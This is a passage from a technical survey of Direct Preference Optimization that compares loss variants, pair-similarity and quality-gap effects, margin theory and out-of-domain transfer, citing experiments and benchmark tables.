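The filtered set was also tiny. The training split held about 370 prompts, so 5% is roughly 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. Part of the benefit may come from training less, and the experiment had no random set of 18 pairs for comparison. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that, refusals dropped again. The gold pairs are better evidence that distinct answers help, since that dataset was full-sized. But their answers also differ widely in quality, and training on them used a learning rate five times lower.

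Later work tries to use similar pairs instead of discarding them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses these ambiguous pairs to compare possible updates, without applying a margin-based loss to them directly.

### Changing the loss

The simplest way to repair the loss is to add the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, this multiplies the chosen answer's gradient by a larger factor than the rejected answer's, so the chosen answer's probability can rise even when the two gradients overlap strongly.

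Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. *Rethinking DPO* points out that DPO's push on the chosen answer shrinks as the learned margin grows, while the supervised push stays at $\alpha$. With the common settings of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the supervised push is at least ten times stronger throughout training, which becomes mostly imitation. In a small run with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the supervised term drove the probability of the chosen answers towards 100% and took the model far from the reference model.

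DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced with their Smaug models, intervenes only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes its purpose as keeping log-likelihoods high on pairs with small edit distances. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r(y_w))\big)$$

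The extra term is zero while the chosen answer's implicit reward is positive, so the loss is the same as in plain DPO. Once the reward turns negative, the loss multiplies it by $1 + \lambda$.

Bounded DPO, the proposal in *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much the model can gain by lowering the rejected answer. It replaces that answer's probability in the loss by a mixture of the trained and reference models:

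$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture never drops below half of the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected answer becomes. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the probability of the chosen answer. With one pair and a loss that falls at every step, the chosen answer can't drop below half of its original probability.

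The table compares the losses using the example from the start of this discussion. It gives each loss's value before and after the chosen answer's log-probability falls from −50 to −60 and the rejected answer's falls from −52 to −82, with beta at 0.1.

| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| DPO with a supervised term, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 1.193 | 0.727 |
| DPO with a supervised term, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5.693 | 6.127 |
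| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.693 | 3.049 |
| Bounded DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.693 | 1.263 |

The change lowers the loss under plain DPO and the version with a weak supervised term, but raises it under the other three. However, DPO-Positive can still reach a low loss if the rejected answer becomes unlikely enough. If the rejected answer's log-ratio fell further, from −30 to −90, the DPO-Positive loss would be only 0.049, with the chosen answer still 22,000 times less likely than at the start. The bounded DPO loss would stay at 1.263.

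In practice the differences were modest. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho et al.) trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 instructions for which a program can check whether the model complied. It also trained the smaller model on reasoning data and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
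|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO beat plain DPO in all three tests, by 1.6 to 2.5 points. The researchers ran each setting only once, and with 541 instructions, sampling error alone is about 1.7 points on a score near 20%. The consistent gains are still mildly encouraging. None of the tests measured refusals, so we can't infer from them whether bounded DPO would have prevented the collapse on SORRY-Bench.

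IPO's loss caps the gap between the two log-ratios, but this does not prevent displacement. In the refusal experiment, IPO lowered the chosen answers' log-probability by 73.4 for Gemma-2B-IT and 65.9 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than DPO did. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty from which DPO derives its loss, looking for penalties that keep the training problem solvable without driving both answers' probabilities to zero.

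### The squeezing effect and other explanations

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that long training on other models' answers makes even desired outputs less likely because it pushes down rejected answers, not because the paired answers are similar. In what they call the squeezing effect, probability taken from an unlikely token goes mostly to the token that was already most likely.

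Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 80%, the chosen token 15% and the rejected token 5%. A step of size 1 that only pushes the rejected token down changes these to about 90%, 9% and 1%, so the chosen token loses probability to the most likely one. DPO also pushes the chosen token up, and with both pushes the probabilities become about 65%, 33% and 1.5%, so the chosen token gains. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for one-token answers when the prompt's internal vector stays fixed. Squeezing can't cause displacement in that setting, so they let the vector change in their theory.

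That proof doesn't rule out squeezing in longer answers. After the first word where the two answers differ, the model predicts tokens in two different contexts, so the upward push on the chosen answer no longer offsets the downward push on the rejected one at the same position. Both mechanisms could then operate.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds squeezing when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one that the model already ranks well below the chosen answer. Such pairs have a small gradient weight, but often not small enough to stop the noisy push against the rejected answer. On this account, the risky pairs are those the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, whereas CHES filtering favours pairs with distinct answers.

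The refusal experiment fits the similarity account better. The harmful pairs came from the model itself, so neither answer was very unlikely. The gold pairs matched refusals with compliant answers from other models, many of which a safety-trained model would rarely write, yet training on these pairs made the chosen answers more likely. However, the experiment covered only one task and two small models, and easy negatives may well do more damage in long runs on fixed data.

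Other pairs in a dataset can add to the problem. Kim and colleagues found that updates for one answer spill over to others, and Razin and colleagues derived a similar effect in theory. When answers are one token long and prompts are related, training on one pair lowers the probability of another pair's chosen token if that token is the first pair's rejected one. It can also do so when the two pairs have no token in common. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity or to the supervised stage before DPO. Neither is necessary, because in the one-token experiment displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt, and also in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

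### When displacement does little harm

Razin and colleagues infer from the many successful models trained with DPO that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning. A request for a workout plan has thousands of good answers, so when one loses probability, another is likely to gain it. In the *Rethinking DPO* tests, plain DPO still raised the smaller model's IFEval score to 25.3, from 23.0 with supervised fine-tuning alone. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct, and several groups have reported that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

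Lowering the probability of rejected answers may even be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO update that does this from the part that raises the probability of chosen answers. On data like the training set, the lowering part had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour. On unfamiliar data, it did affect behaviour later in training, and the paper suggests that it may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. If so, a loss that weakens the lowering part to protect chosen answers could lose some of that benefit.

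DPO also does not generally make models refuse less. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) followed the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training stages and found that its refusal rate on sensitive cultural questions rose at each stage, reaching 18.6% after DPO. On the questions it did answer, the model was much more accurate than the base model.

When refusals do fall, similar pairs are only one possible cause. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured refusals of harmful requests before and after DPO on Chatbot Arena pairs. The rate fell by 9.1 percentage points in a model whose pretraining had ended on web text and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining had ended on safety material. Arena users who want an answer may vote against refusals, in which case the model is learning a preference that is present in the labels. It would help a developer tell these causes apart to count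 the pairs that contain two refusals and to check whether the refusal or the answer usually wins in pairs that contain one of each.

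## How much the quality gap within a pair matters

Two refusals of the same request have similar wording and are usually close in quality. Some of the harm from training on such pairs might therefore come from the small quality gap, in which case developers should look for pairs in which one response is clearly better.

A narrow quality gap makes labels unreliable. If two answers' Bradley-Terry scores differ by 0.2, judges pick the better one about 55% of the time. If the scores differ by 2, they do so about 88% of the time. Wrong labels cancel right ones, so 100 labels leave a surplus of about 10 right ones with the narrow gap and 76 with the wide one. When the answers are close in quality, judges may also choose by length or formatting, and the model then learns to match those preferences.

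A very wide gap could cause a different problem. If the rejected answer is garbled or stops mid-sentence, a model can tell it from the chosen one without learning anything about accuracy or helpfulness. Once the model can do this, the learned margin is large, so the gradient weight is small and the pair has little further influence on training.

### Better chosen answers or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of good chosen answers. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. They used a reward model to score several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then used the scores to build datasets that varied in the size of the gap and the quality of the chosen answers. The table shows average reward scores and win rates on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

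| What changed | Chosen answers' score | Quality gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers, wide gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
| Better answers, narrow gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

Better answers added 8.7 and 7.1 points of win rate when the gap stayed similar, while a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 when the chosen answers were identical. Each extra point of reward score on the chosen answers came with 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for each extra point of gap. The gap barely changed in the first two rows, so the rejected answers must have improved along with the chosen ones, and those rows show the effect of improving both.

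Pan and colleagues also report that a wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points in another comparison. They describe chosen quality as constant there, but the chosen answers scored 0.6 and 1.4 higher in the wide-gap datasets than in the narrow-gap ones, so only the last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the gap.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues sorted five answers per prompt into quality tiers. When the worst answer was always rejected, replacing a low-tier chosen answer with the best one raised the UltraFeedback win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always chosen, replacing a high-tier rejected answer with the worst one raised it from 33.6% to 36.5%. As the rejected answers got worse, three of the five benchmarks improved at every step on UltraFeedback. Performance showed no steady trend on the smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, and Pan and colleagues conclude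 the same overall. The UltraFeedback results suggest that the quality gap has a small but real effect.

The quality of the chosen answer also dominates most clearly on AlpacaEval 2. In the first two rows of the table, better chosen answers raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 3.0 and 1.4 points, and on GSM8K by 0.7 and 2.8. The reward model that defined quality and the language model that judges AlpacaEval 2 may rate the same kind of answer highly, which would enlarge the effect there.

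### Well-separated pairs and extreme pairs

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a much larger effect of the gap. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores. For each prompt they kept seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. They paired the answers by position in this list, making one dataset for each of the 21 possible combinations, and trained four Llama and Mistral models on each dataset.

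The best pairs usually combined a chosen answer at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with a rejected answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2. With the same chosen answers but rejected answers at $\mu + \sigma$, the win rate fell to 34.63%. This 13.5-point drop is about ten times the largest effect that Pan and colleagues found for the gap alone.

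The common practice of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one did about 3 points worse than the best pairs. With this method, drawing more samples per prompt often made the trained model worse. These extreme pairs also produced the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Using the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one did little harm, so the problem came mainly from using the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. Among 200 samples, the lowest-scoring answer may well be so unusual that any model could identify it.

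Pan and colleagues got their best results with the widest gap, but their worst answer was the worst of five, not of 200. Xiao and colleagues similarly recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five samples and choosing the highest-scoring of as many as is practical. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it lies at about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$ on average. The method still worked in their tests, which suggests that the exact position of the rejected answer matters less than avoiding the far tail.

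The two studies disagree less about narrow gaps than they appear to, because Pan and colleagues' narrow gaps may already have been wide enough. If their reward scores behave like Bradley-Terry scores, the better answer would win about 79% of comparisons at a gap of 1.34 and about 99% at a gap of 4.51. Widening the gap would then remove some noise from labels that were already mostly right. Xiao and colleagues' narrowest pairs, by contrast, consisted of two good answers from one model. The gaps can't be put on a common scale because the scores come from different reward models, but a threshold would explain both results, with the size of the gap mattering a lot until one answer is clearly better and little after that.

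### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of a threshold in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Pan and colleagues on each of 21 datasets, using answers written by seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each dataset, one model wrote all the chosen answers and a smaller one wrote all the rejected ones. GPT-4o scored samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The trained models' average score on 11 benchmarks rose with the gap in GPT-4o score between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

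The benefit of better chosen answers levelled off too. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the model being trained, gave smaller gains than expected from the quality gap within each pair. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as the one being trained, improving them further added little.

In the most striking result, the Tülu checkpoint's average rose from 57.2 to 63.4 after training on pairs in which the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. The official Tülu 3 preference data, with chosen answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. On AlpacaEval 2, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 17.8, and the Tülu model trained on the Qwen pairs scored 36.1.

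That contradicts Pan and colleagues' claim that the chosen answers set an upper limit on what DPO can achieve. They support it with the special case in which the density-ratio optimum reproduces the chosen answers, but that case requires a beta of 1. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum goes well past the chosen answers in whatever direction they differ from the rejected ones.

Geng and colleagues demonstrated this overshoot with a harmless style feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two.

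| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

After DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings, the model made almost every word a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis that a model can learn from a difference between two answers that are both worse than its own. It also shows how a narrow quality gap can do harm. If the answers in each pair are equally good but the chosen one consistently has one more heading, DPO can turn that incidental difference into the model's most visible habit, even on prompts it never saw in training.

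Random labelling errors seem less harmful than consistent ones. Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's answer as better without checking, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. Using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from always preferring the larger model's answer. With enough pairs and a clear average gap in quality, disagreement on about one label in five did not visibly lower the score.

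### Why a difference between weak models can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between it and the correct vector. Training makes the student prefer the labels of a better teacher to those of a worse one. This pushes the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, which always has some component in the correct direction.

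The teachers' own mistakes could still spoil the lesson. If $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, the student improves when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap}$$

where the overlap is the inner product between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors. A student with a cosine of 0.8 classifies about 80% of cases correctly, and teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 classify about 67% and 60%. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the overlap has to stay below 0.09. If the errors point in random directions, its typical size is about 0.24 in 10 dimensions but only 0.024 in 1,000. Two poor teachers can therefore improve a better student, provided training stops before the student absorbs their mistakes.

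The assumption about random errors is much safer for arbitrary vectors than for language models. Models trained on similar web text probably share many mistakes, so training a student to prefer one model's responses over another's might strengthen an error that the student already makes.

The hypothesis also failed in two of the 21 datasets. Training on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left the Tülu checkpoint worse than before. The probability of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than anything the checkpoint would write, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour. Because both answers come from strong models of the same family, they may also be similar to each other as well as close in quality.

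### The best gap depends on beta

Developers disagree about whether rejected answers should contrast sharply with the chosen ones or differ from them only slightly. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive an answer for the case in which the chosen answers come from the reference model. If $\pi^*$ is the model that training should produce, the ideal source of rejected answers is

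$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

If the reference model answers correctly half the time and the goal is 90%, the rejected answers should be correct 10% of the time at a beta of 1. At a beta of 0.1, they should be correct about 44.5% of the time, only slightly less often than the chosen ones. Using rejected answers that are correct only 10% of the time at the lower beta would push the odds of a correct answer into the billions. Like the density-ratio result, these figures describe the exact optimum with unlimited data, and real training stops far short of it.

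In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in practice. Their narrow-gap data were the original pairs from HH-RLHF. For the wide-gap data, they kept the chosen answers and replaced the rejected ones with the output of a small fine-tuned model. With the narrow-gap pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42% to 33%, whereas a higher beta tended to help with the wide-gap pairs. The chosen and rejected answers in the wide-gap pairs came from different sources, so a model could have told them apart by style as well as by quality.

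Their method adjusts beta for each batch of training pairs:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $M_0 = 0.5$, a batch with an average margin of 1 gets a beta of 0.13, and one with an average of 0 gets 0.07. Using a separate beta for every pair made training unstable. The method also downweights pairs with extreme margins, since a strongly negative margin may mean the label is wrong, and a strongly positive one may mean the model has nothing more to learn from the pair.

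By default, $\bar M$ is the learned margin, not an outside measure of quality. A pair with a wide quality gap that the model hasn't yet learned has a small $M$, so the method treats it as if the gap were narrow. Wu and colleagues also ran a version with an explicit reward model, which comes closer to adjusting beta to the quality gap itself.

### Why clear preferences can stay misranked

A wide quality gap doesn't guarantee that training will make the better answer more probable than the worse one. Chen and colleagues measured how often chat models give the better answer a higher probability, rather than a higher implicit reward, and found that many well-known models do so on fewer than 60% of pairs. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, four models with about 7 billion parameters, including Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat, scored between 40% and 42%, which is worse than guessing. Perfect training would typically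 have given 93% to 99%.

Length explains part of this, because chosen answers are often longer and each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%. That is still poor, and Chen and colleagues warn that the adjusted figure may mean little in practice, because nobody knows how to sample answers from length-adjusted probabilities.

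The initial error of the reference model explains much of the rest. If its log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the chosen one by $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

If the chosen answer starts with a log-probability 10 lower than the rejected one, closing that gap at a beta of 0.1 requires the loss to fall from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.313. A gap of 50 requires a loss of 0.0067, and a gap of 100 requires 0.000045. If both answers average a log-probability of −1 per token, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer starts with a log-probability 50 lower, regardless of its quality.

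The gradient weight is tiny at such low losses, so DPO rarely reverses a large initial error. In GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, most of the pairs ranked correctly after DPO were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. The easy pairs were much shorter than the hardest ones and tended to have less ambiguous labels. So a clear preference makes a pair easier to learn, but the pair can still be hard to learn because of an initial error that has nothing to do with quality.

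Chen and colleagues also multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A smaller factor makes rankings easier to correct, but ranking accuracy and win rate still eventually diverged, as they had in the ordinary DPO runs. Their theory covers only the training pairs, and they present it as a starting point for studying other data.

### Losses with an explicit margin

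Plain DPO starts to relax as soon as the learned margin is positive. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, make it demand more from pairs with a wider quality gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \Delta_r\big), \qquad \Delta_r = \alpha f\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w) - \mathrm{score}(y_l)\big)$$

The function $f$ increases with the difference between the two answers' quality scores, and $\alpha$ sets its influence. At a learned margin of 1, the gradient weight is 0.27 for a pair with no offset and 0.73 for a pair with an offset of 2, so training still pushes the second pair's margin up strongly. Unlike in IPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss when each pair has a single label, so the offset does not cap the margin.

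Amini and colleagues tested the offset loss on small models. When they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, they compared how much reward each run gained for a given KL divergence from the starting model. Of the runs with the best trade-offs, 66% to 100% used the offset, depending on the number of training pairs. When the task was to avoid toxic text, the share was 57% to 100%. In a summarisation task, with offsets set by human ratings, the model's summaries beat human-written ones more often, on average, than those from plain DPO did.

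Amini and colleagues' advice to use an offset partly conflicts with Wu and colleagues' advice to raise beta. An offset makes the model separate two answers further when the quality gap between them is wide, whereas a higher beta lets the model reach the same learned margin with a smaller change in probabilities. Both can help because Amini and colleagues measure the gap with outside scores, while Wu and colleagues mainly use the margin the model has already learned.

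Outside scores are also imperfect because people find it hard to rate answers consistently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes asking annotators the simpler question of which of two preferences is stronger. Its method, DPO-PoP, infers a margin for each pair from these comparisons.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses the same target margin for every pair and drops the reference model. *MDPO* (2025), on mathematical reasoning, sets out its loss as

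$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, $a(y)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token and $\gamma$ is the target margin. Suppose this average is −1.2 for the chosen answer and −1.0 for the rejected one. With beta at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is −1.4 and the loss is about 1.62. Plain DPO would start this pair at 0.693 whatever the reference model's error. SimPO therefore pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently misranks per token, which addresses the weakness that Chen and colleagues identified.

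*SimPO* (2024) reports that raising the target margin $\gamma$ kept increasing the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A larger $\gamma$ also lowered the average log-probability of chosen answers, and too large a value could cause the model to degenerate.

### What theory adds about margins

Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a margin is necessary. Training minimises a smooth loss in place of the share of misranked pairs, which is the real quantity of interest. Their Theorem 4.3 shows that minimising the loss isn't guaranteed to minimise that share for any family of models that can't separate the scores of some very similar answers by more than a tiny amount.

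Suppose the largest score difference that any model in the family can give two answers is 0.01, with beta already included. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.693, and the best model in the family has a loss of 0.688. Only the best model ranks the pair correctly, but the losses differ by just 0.005. A loss very close to the lowest achievable therefore doesn't guarantee that a model ranks the pair correctly.

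Mohri and Zhong state in their abstract that the ranking error can stay high even when the loss reaches zero. That can't happen with the DPO loss, because every misranked pair adds at least 0.693 to the total. So if the average loss on a set of pairs is 0.069, the model misranks at most 10% of them. Mohri and Zhong also prove that DPO ranks correctly on a finite set of consistent pairs if the model can separate them and its scores can grow without limit.

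Their remedy subtracts a margin $\gamma$ inside the loss. A simplified form of their Theorem 6.2 then bounds the ranking error:

$$\text{ranking error} \le \frac{\text{average shifted loss}}{\log(1 + e^{\gamma})}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, each misranked pair has a loss of at least 2.127 instead of 0.693, which makes errors easier to detect from the loss. But the margin doesn't help with the pair in the example. The best model's shifted loss on it is 2.118, and dividing by 2.127 gives a bound of 99.6%. The full theorem includes an extra term for margins that the model can't reach, and for near-identical answers that term is so large that no useful guarantee is left. The argument supports using margins on pairs that a model can separate, but it doesn't show that margins solve the problem of similar pairs.

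Mohri and Zhong therefore make the margin depend on how different the answers are. Their structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) uses the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \tau\, d(y_w, y_l)\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between the answers, such as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and $\tau$ scales it. This ties the margin to pair similarity and not to the quality gap. The sums 408 and 418 from the earlier example would get almost no margin, although one is right and the other wrong. For code, Mohri and Zhong suggest using edit distance, but a single wrong character can stop a program from running. They also mention setting the margin from a reward model's scores, which would make the method much like DPO with an offset.

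They tested SA-DPO on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct half | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| More similar half | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Most similar fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

SA-DPO's gain over plain DPO is largest when the two answers in a pair are most alike. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small ranking model placed SA-DPO's answers above plain DPO's 58.5% of the time.

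Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the explanation. On 100 pairs of nearly identical answers, plain DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 and a learned margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached 0.003 and about 6.3. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to SA-DPO relaxing the margin on such pairs, but plain DPO has no margin to relax, and the two losses are almost the same when the distance is close to zero. Some other difference between the runs probably contributed. SA-DPO is also meant to learn a smaller margin on answers with the same meaning, but here it learned a larger one.

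Their theory also favours losses that grow faster than DPO's when a pair misses its margin. With a margin of 1 on HH-RLHF, ranking accuracy ended at 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for a cubic loss. The two higher figures almost certainly come from training pairs, since the models Lin and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF reached only 71% to 75% on held-out pairs. The steeper losses fit the labels more closely, presumably including the incorrect labels.

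### Quality gap, similarity and transfer

None of these experiments trains on one distribution and measures the loss of performance on another, as the comparisons of implicit and explicit rewards did. Pan, Xiao, Geng and their colleagues report results on standard benchmarks, whose prompts differ from the training prompts. Their gains therefore reflect some generalisation, but the studies don't measure how much performance is lost. Wu, Amini and their colleagues test on the same kind of task as in training. Mohri and Zhong's ranking results come from test splits of the training datasets, and only their win rate uses a separate set of prompts. There is least evidence about unfamiliar data, where a wide gap that a model can exploit through a trivial cue would do the most damage.

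The modest effect of the quality gap is compatible with the severe effect of pair similarity in the refusal experiment, because the experiments varied different properties and measured different outcomes. Pan and colleagues changed reward scores and measured general ability as an average over everyday questions, which would be unlikely to reveal a collapse in refusals. Their narrow-gap pairs still mostly contained answers from different models, which probably differed considerably in wording and content. Razin and colleagues selected pairs by CHES score, which compares internal representations, and measured whether a model still refused dangerous requests.

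The refusal experiment doesn't fully separate similarity from the quality gap either. Two refusals are similar and nearly equal in quality, and the gold pairs that fixed the problem differed more in both respects. A follow-up experiment could compare pairs that are similar but far apart in quality, such as correct and incorrect solutions that differ by one digit, with pairs of unrelated but equally good answers. Training on each kind and testing both refusals and general ability would show which property causes the damage.

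## Written answers outside the training domain

A benchmark score after DPO depends on both what the model learned and how hard the benchmark is, so measuring transfer requires testing the same model in its training domain and in another one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for the answers that models write in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. The comparisons of implicit and explicit rewards tested how well models rank existing answers.

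The base models Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B were trained on one domain and tested on another. The domains were Reddit posts and news articles for summarisation, engineering and cooking for question answering, and cybercrime and violence for handling requests safely.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In the summarisation test, Karouzos and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that a reward model scores above the group's average. Each model had supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, then preference training on 92,000 pairs of summaries that people had ranked. The reward models for PPO and GRPO were trained on the same Reddit pairs. GPT-5-nano then compared the models' summaries with human ones, both for Reddit posts and for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The table gives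 the models' win rates in per cent.

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 39.1 |
| Supervised only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 39.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 41.7 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 51.1 | 42.8 |

For Llama, the gap between Reddit and news was 31.8 points after DPO and 3.8 after GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods that train on fixed pairs over-specialise and fail to transfer unless they also use data from the target domain.

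DPO, PPO and GRPO ended within 2 points of one another on news, each 22 to 24 points above supervised training alone, so the news scores don't support so strong a conclusion. GRPO's gap is small because it improved Reddit summaries by only 3 points, and PPO's is negative because it made them 15 points worse. The three methods were about equally good choices for news summaries alone, but DPO was the best choice for both kinds.

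Much of the gap also doesn't come from preference training, since Llama already had a gap of 29 points before any training. In another run, Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama only on news articles, and after DPO it won 95.8% of comparisons on Reddit and 78.5% on news. This model can't have over-specialised to Reddit because it never trained on it, so the human summaries of Reddit posts are probably easier to beat.

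DPO multiplied Llama's odds of winning by about 6 on Reddit and by about 2.5 on news, so part of what the model learned applied only to Reddit. But its win rate on the unfamiliar news articles still rose by 22 percentage points, which shows that the training transferred successfully, though incompletely. The gain was the same size when the researchers skipped the supervised stage, from 16.0% to 38.3%.

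OLMo's results show that a small gap between Reddit and news scores can be misleading. After DPO on Reddit pairs, its two scores were within a point of each other, but its Reddit score had fallen by 2.4 points and its news score had risen by only 2.7, so there was almost no improvement that could have transferred. When the supervised stage included news as well as Reddit summaries, DPO on the same pairs took OLMo to 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news. This second model is far better at summarising news than the first, despite its gap of 20.9 points.

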